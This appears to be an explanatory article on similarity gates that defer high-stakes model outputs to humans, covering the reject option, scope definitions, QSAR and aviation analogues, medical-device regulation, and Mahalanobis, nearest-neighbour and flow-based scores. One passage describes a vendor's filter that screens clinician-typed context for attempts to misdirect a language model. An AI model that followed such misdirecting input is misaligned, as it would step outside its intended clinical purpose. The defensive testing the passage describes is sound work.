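# Similarity gates: using input-similarity scores to decide when a clinical or other high-stakes model should be applied

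## What a similarity gate is and why it is proposed

A similarity gate is a check on the inputs to a predictive model. It measures how closely each new input resembles the data used to build or test the model. If the input is similar enough, people use the model's answer, and otherwise a human decides without it. Most proposals come from medicine, where the input is a patient's scan or record and the human is a clinician. Chemical safety and aviation have closely related ideas.

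A program that reads chest X-rays is a statistical model, a function that turns an image into an answer such as "pneumonia" or "no finding". Its developers fitted that function to training data, perhaps a hundred thousand films from a few hospitals, each labelled with a radiologist's reading. If a hospital with a different make of scanner installs the program, the new films will have a different contrast and grain. The program will still give an answer for each film, even though nobody knows whether the difference affects its accuracy. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) begin their survey, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, with the problem that a machine-learning model always returns a prediction, even when the prediction is likely to be wrong.

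*Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* (2022) reports that the system's F1 score fell from 0.831 in the training setting to 0.653 at Phu Tho General Hospital in Vietnam. F1 combines the share of abnormal films the system catches with the share of its alarms that are right. Differences in scanners and imaging protocols may have contributed to the drop, but so may other factors. Abnormal films made up 48.4% of the training data but only 27.9% of the hospital's test films. Many of the films the system missed showed broken ribs or collarbones, which appeared in just 0.46% of its training examples. The radiologists also had clinical information that the system lacked. No gate could prevent all of this drop. When abnormal films get rarer, a larger share of the system's alarms are false even if it reads each film as well as before, so F1 falls although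 no single film looks unusual.

A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it receives in use. *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?*, a 2026 review, lists the usual sources when a model moves from one large specialist centre to a community hospital: scanner type, acquisition settings, contrast agents, patient demographics and how common each disease is. Shifts also occur when a hospital makes no deliberate changes. Lundström and Lindvall (2022), in *Mapping the Landscape of Care Providers’ Quality Assurance Approaches for AI*, mention a software update on a CT scanner and a pandemic that changes who comes in for imaging. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is a single input that is unlikely to have come from the process that produced the training data.

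### Score, threshold, gate

The gate compares a similarity score, which measures how closely an input resembles a reference set (usually the training data), with a threshold. If the score is below the threshold, the gate defers, meaning it withholds the model's output and leaves the decision to a human.

For a bare example, consider the foot. The developers behind *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness* (2026) deliberately fed an X-ray of a foot to a chest model. The model returned "No finding", a clean result for lungs that were not in the picture. A separate module measured how far the image lay from the training films, using the numerical features that the network extracts from each image. The distance came to 71.65 against a threshold of 55.56, and the module rejected the film. (A distance is a similarity score turned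 upside down, so high values mean unfamiliar.)

The foot also failed a check on confidence, a different quantity that is computed from the model's own output and should track how sure the model is of its answer. The highest probability the model gave to any answer was 0.541, below the required 0.768. But the foot passed a check on entropy, another output-based measure, which captures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible answers.

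A foot X-ray is easy to tell from a chest X-ray. *Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Shifts in Chest X-ray Imaging* (Karimi, Farnia and Bae, 2025) tested a smaller difference, using similarity scores to distinguish side-on chest films from frontal ones with 97.5% accuracy, though a radiographer can also see that difference at a glance. Inputs that differ slightly in several ways are harder to sort, and they have no natural cutoff. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026), which sorts patients by similarity to judge a model at a new hospital, acknowledges that patients rarely divide cleanly into "similar" and "dissimilar". It scores each patient in the development data against that whole dataset and sets the threshold at a chosen percentile of those scores. Somebody still has to choose the percentile, and if nine in ten development patients pass, the gate rejects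 one in ten of the patients whose data were used to build the model.

In a hypothetical example, a model gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, an error rate of 10%. The gate defers 200 cases, including 60 of the 100 errors. Coverage, the share of inputs on which people use the model's output, is 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. Selective error, the model's error rate on the inputs that the gate accepts, is 40 out of 800, or 5%, which is half the original error rate.

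That 5% excludes the outcomes of the other 200 patients, who still need a diagnosis. It would be the same even if a clinician misdiagnosed all of them. The gate also discarded 140 correct answers to remove 60 wrong ones.

### Origins in the reject option

Engineers worked out this kind of trade-off for machines that read printed characters. C. K. Chow wrote the two founding papers, both reprinted in Ashok Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). In 1957 Chow was at the Burroughs Corporation, working on how to recognise numerals in magnetic ink on business documents such as cheques. He gave the machine an extra output, "reject", for ambiguous characters, and assigned a penalty to every outcome. The penalty was higher for a misreading than for a rejection, usually much higher, because undetected errors were the main worry. It was lowest for a correct reading.

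By the time of his 1970 paper Chow was at IBM, and his rejected characters went to a rescan or to manual inspection. The rule he analysed accepts an input $v$ only if the most probable class, given that input, is probable enough:

$$\max_i P(i \mid v) \ge 1 - t$$

If a correct reading costs nothing and an error costs 1, then $t$ is the cost of a rejection. So if manual inspection costs a tenth as much as an error, the machine should reject whenever its best answer is less than 90% probable. No other rule rejects fewer inputs at the same error rate. Chow also showed that each further rejection removes about $t$ errors, so at $t = 0.1$, ten further rejections remove about one. As the error rate falls, it takes more rejections to remove each further error, because the machine would have read a growing share of the rejected characters correctly.

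Chow's rule assumes that the designer knows the true probabilities, and it rejects inputs based only on confidence, so it does not solve the problem of the unfamiliar scanner. In one of Chow's examples, two kinds of character produce measurements that follow bell curves of equal width, and the rule rejects a measurement only if it falls in a band around the midpoint between the curves. The rule accepts a measurement far outside both curves and classifies it with near certainty, even though neither character normally produces anything like it, because the decision depends only on which curve fits better.

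Hendrickx and colleagues therefore separate ambiguity rejection, which is Chow's line of work, from novelty rejection, which screens out inputs too dissimilar to the training examples. A similarity gate performs novelty rejection. The simplest kind is a filter that doesn't use the model's output, so developers can add it to any existing model, and it is clear why a case was accepted or rejected. Hendrickx and colleagues note that such a filter often rejects less well because it has no information about where the model makes mistakes.

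The vocabulary of coverage comes from El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. They treat the whole arrangement as a pair: a classifier $f$, and a selection function $g$ that equals 1 when the system accepts an input and 0 when it rejects it. (They also allow values in between, for systems that accept at random.) Coverage is the average of $g$. The risk, which is selective error when every mistake counts as 1, is the average loss on the accepted inputs:

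$$R(f,g) = \frac{E[\,\ell(f(X),Y)\, g(X)\,]}{E[\,g(X)\,]}$$

In the example above, that is 0.04 divided by 0.80, or 0.05. They argue that the two quantities trade off, so neither is very informative alone. For example, a system can reach zero error by rejecting every input. They also proved that rejecting every input is sometimes the only way to guarantee zero error. This is true for some distributions even when the data has no noise and the classifier is as simple as a straight dividing line.

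### The safety argument

Lundström and Lindvall make the most direct case for gates in hospitals, in a review of how care providers could check the quality of imaging AI. They reason that a good model performs as expected on the vast majority of cases, and that a department can usually read the few others by hand. If a method could flag every case that is out of scope, meaning outside the range where using the model is justified, "much of the AI safety issue would be resolved". They call this the allure of such methods, and add that a common way to build one is to compare the case with the training data. Hospitals have started to use such gates, and the sepsis-warning model COMPOSER has run on patients with one.

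The argument needs four premises:

1. Errors concentrate among dissimilar inputs.
2. The human who receives a deferred case decides it better than the model would have.
3. The score and the threshold keep working at new sites and over time.
4. The gain outweighs the cost in delay, workload and exclusion.

The gate helped in the 1,000-case example only because errors were concentrated among the low-similarity cases it deferred. Had it deferred 200 cases at random, it would have caught about 20 errors instead of 60, and selective error would have stayed at 10%. Supporters tend to treat this concentration as established. Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues, who include scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration, write in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (2024) that models often fail on data that deviates from their training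 distribution. *Unsupervised out-of-distribution detection for safer robotically guided retinal microsurgery* (2023) makes the stronger claim that models typically give wrong answers with high confidence on such inputs.

Even if both are right, they don't imply that most failures happen on strange inputs, which the argument requires. If only 20 of the 1,000 films are strange and the model errs on half of them, a perfect detector of strange films removes 10 errors and leaves 90. The share of errors that fall on strange inputs has to be measured. *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation* (2026) uses routine scans to test whether OOD scores identify the failures of a liver-outlining model already deployed at a Texas cancer centre.

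Handing a case to a clinician helps only if the clinician does better on it than the model, and a film that looks unusual because the patient moved is blurred for the clinician too. *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* (2026) supports deferral but does not assume the clinician is infallible, because experts disagree and a hurried correction may be wrong. Deferral may also change how clinicians decide, since *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that missed diagnoses increased even though the overall harm from automation bias fell.

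A hospital wants a gate because its data may differ from the developer's, but the developer set the gate's threshold on the developer's own data, so the threshold may not hold at the hospital either. The formal guarantees for such thresholds assume exchangeability, roughly that the new cases and the ones used to set the threshold come from the same mix in no particular order. *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* notes that deployment at an outside site strains this assumption. There are also changes that a similarity score cannot detect. Lundström and Lindvall point out that the right way to interpret the inputs can change while the inputs stay the same. They recommend several overlapping checks over any single tool, which is much more modest than the hope that flagging would resolve most of the problem.

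*Learning with Rejection* argues that abstaining, which in medicine may mean additional tests, is often more acceptable than making an error. That is often true, but false alarms also take up staff time, and the patients a gate turns away are by construction those least like the patients in the training data. Chow could use a single number for the penalty because he treated every rejected character the same. In medicine, the consequences of deferral vary. Deferring a film takes a few minutes when a radiologist is in the next room, but it may leave the patient with no reading at night in a clinic that bought the software because it has no radiologist.

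## What counts as in scope

"In scope" can mean at least three things. It can refer to the intended use, which is the manufacturer's written statement of what a device does, which patients and conditions it is for, and who should use it. Regulators authorise a device for that use. It can also refer to the tested range, the kinds of case on which somebody has measured the model's accuracy, or to the training distribution, the mix of examples the developers fitted the model to.

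A case can be in scope because it is close to the training data, because the manufacturer intended the model for it, or because the model has been tested on cases like it. Similarity gates usually measure closeness to the training data, which would be harmless if all three meanings picked out the same patients. A careful firm tries to make them match by writing down the intended use, gathering training data to fit it, and testing the model on new patients of the same kind. But the match is never exact, and a similarity score can't detect some of the gaps.

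### Where the meanings come apart

Consider a hypothetical program that a regulator has authorised to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays of adults.

Suppose a 50-year-old with a cough, the kind of patient the model is intended for, is X-rayed on a new type of machine that produced none of the training films. The film is outside the training data and probably outside the tested range. The patient is still within the intended use, unless the manufacturer listed the compatible machines and left this one out. A similarity gate may well defer the film, whether or not the new machine affects the model's accuracy.

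A tall fourteen-year-old's film can look much like a small adult's. The program's intended use excludes her and nobody has tested it on children, but the gate accepts her film because the training data contains many similar ones. The gate is working as designed, since it only compares images. A simple check of her date of birth would have stopped the film.

New diseases cause a similar problem. The hazy patches of COVID-19 pneumonia look much like those of other viral pneumonias, so in early 2020 a COVID-19 patient's film could have had many close neighbours in a training set with no COVID-19 in it. The film also fell within the literal wording of the intended use, and "pneumonia" was the correct answer. But if the program also estimated how urgently each patient needed care, it would base that estimate on the course of older diseases. Lundström and Lindvall warned about this kind of change.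 A better similarity measure wouldn't catch it, because the diseases differ in what happens to the patient afterwards.

A foot X-ray is outside the intended use, the tested range and the training data all at once.

| Case | Intended use | Tested range | Training data | Likely result of a similarity gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, unfamiliar machine | Inside, unless the label lists machines | Probably outside | Outside | May defer |
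| Child with an adult-looking film | Outside | Outside | No children, but close neighbours | Accepts |
| New disease that resembles an old one | Inside, read literally | Outside | No such cases, but close neighbours | Accepts |
| Foot | Outside | Outside | Outside | Defers |

Gates do well at rejecting limb X-rays. Besides the single foot described earlier, *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness* reports a test on 400 X-rays of limbs. The module rejected all 400, but it also wrongly rejected 14 of 400 chest films.

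The same team also tested its model on CheXpert, a public collection of American chest films. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that the model scores a random film with a certain finding higher than a random film without it (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The average was 0.9525 on held-out films from the original Vietnamese dataset and 0.849 on CheXpert. These averages aren't strictly comparable, because the CheXpert figure includes findings, such as pneumonia, that have no label in the original dataset. Like the case in the first row of the table, the CheXpert films fit the model's purpose but come from somewhere new. The team tested its gate only on limb images and did not report how many CheXpert films the gate would have rejected. There is therefore good evidence that the gate works on images a radiographer would catch anyway, but no evidence that it works on the films where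 accuracy seems to have dropped.

### Ranges, scores and subject classifiers

The simplest way to draw a boundary is with fixed ranges. Frahm, Patil and colleagues (2025) did this in *Predictive modeling of significance thresholding in activation likelihood estimation meta-analysis*, for a tool that helps researchers combine brain-imaging studies. Researchers use this kind of analysis to test whether the brain locations where many experiments reported activity cluster more than they would by chance. To find out what chance would produce, the standard software scatters the points at random through a brain template thousands of times, which can take hours. Frahm and colleagues trained a model to predict the resulting significance cutoff immediately, using only the number of experiments, the number of people in each, and the number of locations each reported.

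The tool relies on the model only for datasets of 10 to 150 experiments, in which no experiment has more than 300 subjects or 150 locations. For any other dataset, it shows a warning and runs the slow simulation. These limits match the 68,100 simulated datasets on which the team trained the model. Validation on 11 real datasets supported these limits. One dataset, on dementia, included experiments with 634 and 175 locations, and the model made by far its largest errors there on two of the three kinds of cutoff. Excluding that dataset raised the share of variance explained from 98.5% to 99.6% for one of the two. The model still predicted the third kind of cutoff well for the dementia dataset, even though it was out of range.

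This is about as favourable a setting as a gate can have. Frahm and colleagues generated the training data themselves, so they know exactly what range it covers. The fallback is the method that the model imitates, so deferral adds some hours of computing but loses no accuracy. The tool also uses the rejected prediction, stopping the simulation early if the predicted and simulated cutoffs agree after about a thousand rounds. A hospital that defers a scan usually has none of these advantages.

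Even here, fixed ranges don't account for how much training data falls in each part of the range. Only 2,800 of the 68,100 simulated datasets, about 4%, came from the batch that went up to 300 subjects or 150 locations. A dataset containing only experiments with 280 subjects and 140 locations would pass every check, although the model trained on few examples like it.

A hospital can also set fixed ranges, such as a minimum age and a list of scanners. Staff can read these limits in advance and check the record against them. The limits would exclude the fourteen-year-old, but not a badly blurred film or a foot image filed as a chest image.

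With a learned score, nobody has to list the model's limits. The chest X-ray team, for example, set its distance threshold at the 95th percentile for a sample of ordinary chest films. Such a score can catch problems nobody thought to list, including the misfiled foot X-ray. But doctors can't look up beforehand whether a patient qualifies, and a medically trivial difference may change the score as much as an important one.

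For systems that take text, developers can instead have a language model classify each question by subject. Ren (2026) did this in *mamabench and mamaretrieval* to build mamabench, a set of 25,949 questions on maternal, newborn, child and reproductive health for testing an assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar. Ren took the questions from seven existing sources. Where a source also covered other specialties, a language model sorted each question into one of the four subjects or "none".

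Whether a question was in scope depended on its main clinical concept, regardless of who the patient was. A question about a wrist fracture in a pregnant woman is out of scope because the pregnancy is incidental. Postpartum depression is in scope because the recent birth is part of the condition. A similarity score could easily misclassify the fracture question, since a text that mentions weeks of pregnancy and antenatal visits shares a lot of vocabulary with real maternity questions.

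Ren compared the classifier with a much larger model, which agreed with it on 98.1% of 4,988 questions. But the two models belong to the same family, and Ren acknowledges that this tests self-consistency more than independence. Agreement with the existing labels on a set of Kenyan clinical cases was lower, at 86.8%. Ren attributes most of the disagreements to the new rule being deliberately stricter. These figures show that the rule gives repeatable results, but no clinician judged which labels were right, so it is still unclear whether the rule draws the line in the right place.

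Ren used the classifier to filter test questions, where wrongly excluding one does little harm. The same rule would be more doubtful for deciding whether to apply a model in live use. If a midwife asks which painkiller to give a pregnant woman with a broken wrist, the main concept is the fracture, but the pregnancy affects which drugs are safe.

These methods suit different meanings of scope. A subject classifier applies a written rule, so it suits the intended use. A learned score captures the training data. Fixed ranges can express either, depending on whether the limits come from the label or the data. To cover the tested range, a developer could compute the score against test cases instead of training cases, so that a close match means the model has been tested on similar patients. It seems sensible for a hospital to check the intended use first, using the patient's age and the scanner's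 model number, and to reserve the score for problems that no list anticipates.

### Applicability domains in chemical safety

Chemical regulators have used an explicit notion of scope for two decades. A quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) model predicts a property of a chemical, such as its toxicity to fish, from its structure. Companies use these models to avoid laboratory tests, many of which kill animals. In 2004 the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on five principles for validating QSAR models for regulatory use. The third is that a model should have "a defined domain of applicability". The OECD's 2007 guidance describes this domain as the range of chemical structures and responses within which the model predicts with a given reliability.

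Modellers compute the domain in several ways. The simplest is a box, which requires each descriptor of the new molecule, such as its weight or how readily it dissolves in fat, to lie within the range of the training chemicals. A box can have large corners that contain no training chemicals, so many modellers add a distance measure. A common one is leverage, which measures how far a chemical's descriptors lie from the centre of the training set. A common warning level is three times the average leverage of the training chemicals. Other methods look for fragments of the molecule that never occur in the training set, or compare the molecule with its nearest neighbours there.

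None of these measures is enough if the molecule acts in an unexpected way. Many simple chemicals poison fish through a narcotic effect, which a model can predict well from fat solubility alone. Propanol and allyl alcohol both have three carbon atoms and one alcohol group, and they dissolve in fat about equally well. But allyl alcohol is more than a thousand times as toxic to fish, because their enzymes turn it into a reactive poison. The same problem arises when a new disease looks like an old one. The standard form for reporting a QSAR prediction therefore has separate entries for descriptors, structural fragments, mechanism and, where it matters, metabolism. A similarity score addresses the first two, but someone who knows chemistry has to judge the others.

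European law goes further than the OECD principle, which concerns the model, by requiring a scope check for each chemical. Under REACH, the EU's main chemicals regulation, a company may submit a QSAR result in place of a test only if the model is scientifically valid, the substance falls within its applicability domain, the result is adequate for the purpose, and the company documents the method. The regulation does not specify how to check the domain. If the substance falls outside it, the company has to find other evidence or run the test. That can take months, which is acceptable for a product registration but would not be for a patient with a suspected stroke.

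### Operational design domains in aviation

In its 2024 concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines the operational design domain as the conditions under which a machine-learning component is designed to work as intended. EASA borrowed the term from self-driving cars. For a hypothetical camera system that finds the runway during landing, the domain might cover daylight, certain runway surfaces, a minimum visibility and a range of distances and approach angles.

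EASA expects the developer to write this list early and use it throughout. The developer collects data to cover the domain and verifies the component across it. In operation, the system should monitor whether inputs stay within the domain, in both range and distribution, and notify the crew or other users if they don't. The range check resembles the brain-imaging tool's limits, and the distribution check comes close to a similarity gate. Because the design, the tests and the monitoring all use the same list, the three meanings of scope are much less likely to diverge.

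The approach depends on a list of parameters that captures most of what matters, because a monitor can only check the parameters somebody chose. An engineer can measure visibility and approach angle, but nobody has a comparable list for patients, who differ in many ways that no instrument records. EASA's paper is non-binding guidance for applicants. The agency opened a consultation on more formal specifications in November 2025.

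### Rules for medical devices

The general medical device rules in the United States, the EU and Britain do not require a device to score each input for similarity to its training data. Regulators rely on a written intended use, testing before sale, instructions to the user and monitoring after sale. A manufacturer may add a gate, and several existing duties would then apply to it.

The most detailed US document is *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on what firms should include when they apply to market an AI device. Its recommendations are non-binding, and FDA's website still marked it as a draft in July 2026. FDA has put the final version on the "B-list" of its plans, the lower of two priority levels.

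The FDA asks firms to describe a device's intended use, including who will operate it, in what setting, and how much it automates compared with current care. If the software takes images from another machine, the label should list the compatible machines or their specifications, and the acceptable ways of acquiring the image. A fixed list like this would settle the case of the adult on the unfamiliar scanner, provided somebody at the hospital checks it.

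Most of the effort goes into establishing the tested range. The FDA wants firms to explain how their test patients represent the intended population in disease severity, demographics, equipment and type of hospital. Test data should generally come from sites not used in development, and the agency suggests that at least three geographically diverse American sites may be appropriate. It also recommends reporting accuracy separately by patient group, site and data-collection equipment, partly because a model can overfit to features of particular scanners or clinics that have little to do with the patient's condition.

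The closest FDA comes to requesting a gate is asking firms to describe "any quality control criteria or algorithms" for the input data and to explain how these fit the intended patients and setting. This applies to checks a firm has already decided to include. FDA also asks how the firm set any thresholds, which would include a gate's threshold.

A similarity score can miss differences in how a data field is defined. In one of FDA's examples, a hospital and a manufacturer both have a field called "sex", but one records sex at birth and the other records what patients report. Every entry would score as normal because both fields contain the same words. FDA's remedy is for the manufacturer to define such terms explicitly in the instructions.

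In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 ties a device to its intended purpose, defined by what the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions, in promotional material and in the clinical evaluation. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale. Most diagnostic software is in this group.

Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must use data that is relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose, and must account for the setting where people will use the system. Their instructions must include specifications for the input data where appropriate. They must also design the system so that its overseers can understand its limits, notice anomalies, disregard or override its output, and stop it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency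 to rely too much on a machine's answer.

The Act also requires a hospital that controls the input data to ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring an input check, and a hospital could use a similarity gate to help it comply. But "representative" describes a body of data rather than a single patient's scan, so it would be a stretch to read the clause as a duty to score each scan. The Act requires resilience to errors and inconsistencies too, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible means, but it doesn't prescribe a gate.

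Manufacturers do not yet have to meet these duties, which the EU postponed in July 2026. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by area of use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed changing the device rules so that most of the Act's high-risk duties would no longer apply directly to medical devices.

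Britain's device regulations date from 2002, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has been using the AI Airlock programme to find where they fall short. Companies test their products with the regulator's advice and report what they learn. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) collects these accounts, with a warning that they are the companies' views and not MHRA policy.

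Two of the case studies deal directly with the scope of the intended purpose. One comes from TORTUS AI, whose software transcribes a consultation and uses a language model to draft the clinical note. Such tools are meant for almost any patient with almost any condition, so the intended use excludes very few inputs. But the note from an ordinary consultation can contain a clinical inference that nobody voiced, which moves the tool from recording towards helping to diagnose. TORTUS AI calls this "scope drift". A similarity gate on the input would not detect it, because the consultation itself is not unusual.

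TORTUS AI tested two safeguards, one of which looks for invented content in the finished note and reduces it. This safeguard cut the share of text segments showing scope drift from 2.2% to 0.3% in simulated consultations and from 2.9% to 1.3% in real ones. The company ran the tests and analysed the results itself.

The other safeguard does check an input, the extra context that clinicians can type for the language model. A filter screens this text for instructions outside the tool's purpose, such as a request for a treatment plan. It worked in simulations with many deliberate attempts to misdirect the model, but had little effect in real use, probably because clinicians rarely try to misdirect it.

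TORTUS AI also reports that there is no established mechanism for detecting when a device drifts from its intended purpose, and that detection depends largely on clinicians reviewing each note before filing it. The company's software is in Class I, the lowest-risk class, which manufacturers certify themselves, so no outside body oversees how they monitor these products after release. The company warns that different manufacturers may identify drift inconsistently.

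## How similarity to the training data is measured

To build a similarity gate, developers first turn each input into a list of numbers, called its representation. They then choose a reference set to compare it with, a formula that turns the comparison into a score, and a threshold. Researchers mostly try to improve the formula, but the representation probably matters more, because no formula can detect a difference that the numbers leave out.

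The simplest representation is the raw measurements, such as a patient's blood results or the brightness of every pixel in an image. Raw values can work for a short list of blood results, but they work badly for images, because shifting an image a centimetre sideways changes almost every pixel without changing anything medically relevant. Most developers therefore use features, which are the intermediate numbers a neural network computes before it produces an answer. The network's early layers respond to edges and textures, later layers combine these into patterns that help with its task, and the last hidden layer is used to compute the answer. The features can come from the model that the gate controls or from an unrelated network.

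*Unsupervised out-of-distribution detection for safer robotically guided retinal microsurgery* compares a similarity score fitted to a raw sensor signal with the same kind of score fitted to features from a network trained to classify everyday photographs. The sensor is on an injection needle held by a robot, and a model uses its signal to estimate the needle's distance from the retina. The team corrupted a growing share of 2,000 short recordings from a pig's eye and had a gate based on each score reject that same share. With the photograph network's features, the average error in the accepted distance estimates stayed almost constant, even when 90% of the recordings were corrupt. With the raw signal, the error was higher than with no gate. That can happen if a gate rejects many good recordings and lets corrupt ones through, because the corrupt ones then make up a larger share of those it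 accepts.

Developers can clean the reference set first. The eye-surgery team hand-picked 334 recordings in which the retina was identifiable. These needed no distance labels, so they could also have come from outside the model's training data. The reference set determines what counts as familiar. If it contains many patients with pacemakers, a pacemaker will not raise a new X-ray's distance from the set much. If it contains a few misfiled foot X-rays, other foot X-rays may pass the gate.

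### Mahalanobis distance

Suppose a clinic records height and arm span and standardises both, so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Tall people usually have long arms, and here the correlation is 0.9. Anna is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both measurements. Ben is 1.5 above average in height but 1.5 below average in arm span. None of these values is unusual by itself, so both patients pass a range check. They are also the same ordinary distance from the mean, $\sqrt{1.5^2 + 1.5^2} = 2.12$. But Ben's combination of height and arm span is extremely rare, unlike Anna's, which is common.

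In 1936 the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis proposed a distance that accounts for this. It measures how far a point lies from the mean relative to how much the data vary in that direction:

$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}$$

Here $z$ is the representation of the new input and $\mu$ is the mean of the reference set. $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each measurement varies and how each pair varies together. For two standardised measurements with correlation $\rho$, the formula becomes

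$$D^2 = \frac{z_1^2 - 2\rho z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

For Anna, this is (2.25 − 4.05 + 2.25) / 0.19, or about 2.37, so her distance is about 1.5. For Ben, the middle term changes sign, so the result is 8.55 / 0.19 = 45 and his distance is about 6.7. If height and arm span jointly follow a bell curve, about 31% of people are farther out than Anna, but only about one in six billion is farther out than Ben.

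Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied this distance to the features of neural networks. They computed a separate mean for each class the network can recognise, such as "pneumonia" and "no finding", and one covariance matrix shared by all classes. The score is the distance to the nearest class mean. (Some papers use the squared distance, which ranks inputs in the same order.)

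The score makes most sense if the features of each class follow a bell curve, because the logarithm of a bell curve's height at a point is $-D^2/2$ plus a constant. Lee and colleagues had theoretical grounds to hope for this, because if each class follows a bell curve with the same covariance, the class probabilities take exactly the form that the final layer of a standard classifier computes. But the final layer has that form whatever the features look like, so the argument only makes bell curves plausible.

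Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) ran a statistical test on such features in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* and found that the features did not follow bell curves. With enough images, a test like this also flags small departures from a bell curve that do little harm. A more serious problem arises when the data form clusters that don't match the classes. Suppose a hospital trains a model on infants and adults and fits a single mean to all of them. The mean may fall near a ten-year-old, a kind of patient the training data does not contain, and the gate would treat that child as highly typical.

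The covariance matrix is also hard to estimate, because the number of entries grows with the square of the number of features. A lung-cancer project described below uses 1,488 features per scan, so its matrix has about 1.1 million separate entries, but its developers had only a few hundred lung-cancer scans. With fewer scans than features, the plain estimate of $\Sigma$ has no inverse, so the formula cannot be used. Developers therefore blend the estimate with a simpler matrix or reduce the number of features. *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes an earlier project that averaged neighbouring features of medical scans until fewer than 10,000 were left, which is still a large number.

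Results also vary between similar networks. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that the score wrongly accepted 58.2% of images unlike the training data when it used features from one strong image classifier, but only 31.3% with a similar classifier. The paper traces this variation to the length of the feature vectors, which varies far more than the score's bell-curve assumption implies, and proposes rescaling them. Developers therefore still have to test the score on their own model, even if it worked well on someone else's.

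### Distance to the nearest neighbours

Sun and colleagues avoid the bell curve by measuring the distance to individual training cases. They rescale every feature vector to length 1, compute the distance from the new input $z^*$ to each training vector, and sort the distances. The score is the $k$-th smallest:

$$r_k(z^*) = \lVert z^* - z_{(k)} \rVert_2$$

The ten-year-old would now be far from every infant and every adult, so the gate would probably reject the case.

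If $k$ is 1, a single foot image misfiled in the training data is enough to let similar images through. Sun and colleagues used $k = 50$ for a training set of 50,000 small photographs. But a large $k$ can penalise small groups. If the training data contains 30 patients with a rare bone disease, the 50th neighbour of a new patient with that disease must be someone without it. The gate may then reject the patient even though the model has learned from 30 similar ones.

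With features from the same network, the nearest-neighbour score accepted 29% of foreign images on average and the Mahalanobis score 38%, although the Mahalanobis score did better on three of the five foreign sets. A nearest-neighbour gate must store the features of every training case, while a Mahalanobis gate needs only the means and the covariance matrix. Modern software can search even very large collections of stored features quickly.

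### Density estimates and normalizing flows

A third approach estimates the density of the training data, meaning how concentrated it is around each point. An input in a region of low density counts as unfamiliar. The Mahalanobis score assumes the data follow bell curves, while a normalizing flow can fit much more complicated distributions.

A flow is a reversible function $f$ that turns points from a standard bell curve into points that look like the training data. To score an input $x$, the gate runs the function backwards and applies

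$$p_X(x) = p_Z\!\left(f^{-1}(x)\right)\left|\det \frac{\partial f^{-1}(x)}{\partial x}\right|$$

The first factor is the density of the bell curve at the point that $x$ came from. The second corrects for how much $f$ stretches the space around that point. If $f$ doubles every value along a single line, it spreads the same points over twice the length, so the density at each point halves. In practice, $f$ is a chain of simple steps. In a common design, each step leaves some of the numbers unchanged and uses them to calculate how much to shift and scale the others. The step can be reversed because the same shift and scale can be recalculated from the unchanged numbers. Training adjusts the steps to give the training data as high a density as possible.

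Flows can fail badly in a similarity gate when they score raw images. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, describe a flow trained on pictures of clothing that gave handwritten digits a higher density than clothing. They argue that a flow reaches a high density whenever it can predict some pixels from others, and in almost any picture a pixel resembles its neighbours. The flow learned to use this resemblance on clothing, and it works just as well on digits. Large plain areas are the easiest to predict, so simple images can score as extremely typical. By the same reasoning, a badly blurred X-ray might score as more typical than the sharp ones in the training data.

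Training on more data of the same kind would not necessarily help. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density there is another with identical values on every training image and arbitrarily high values on any finite set of out-of-distribution images. The training objective is the same for both, so which one the model learns depends on the design of the flow. Other researchers have proposed corrections for image complexity and for plain backgrounds, but *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (2024) reports that existing methods still fail in specific cases. In the eye-surgery tests, a flow fitted to the sensor signal also did worse than having no gate.

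Much of the problem goes away if the flow works on features. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated their tests with features from a network trained on a large collection of photographs. They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a random foreign image scores as more foreign than a random familiar one. Flows fitted to celebrity faces or to house numbers scored close to the maximum of 1. A flow fitted to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, reached only 0.73 when the foreign images were house numbers.

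### What the representation leaves out

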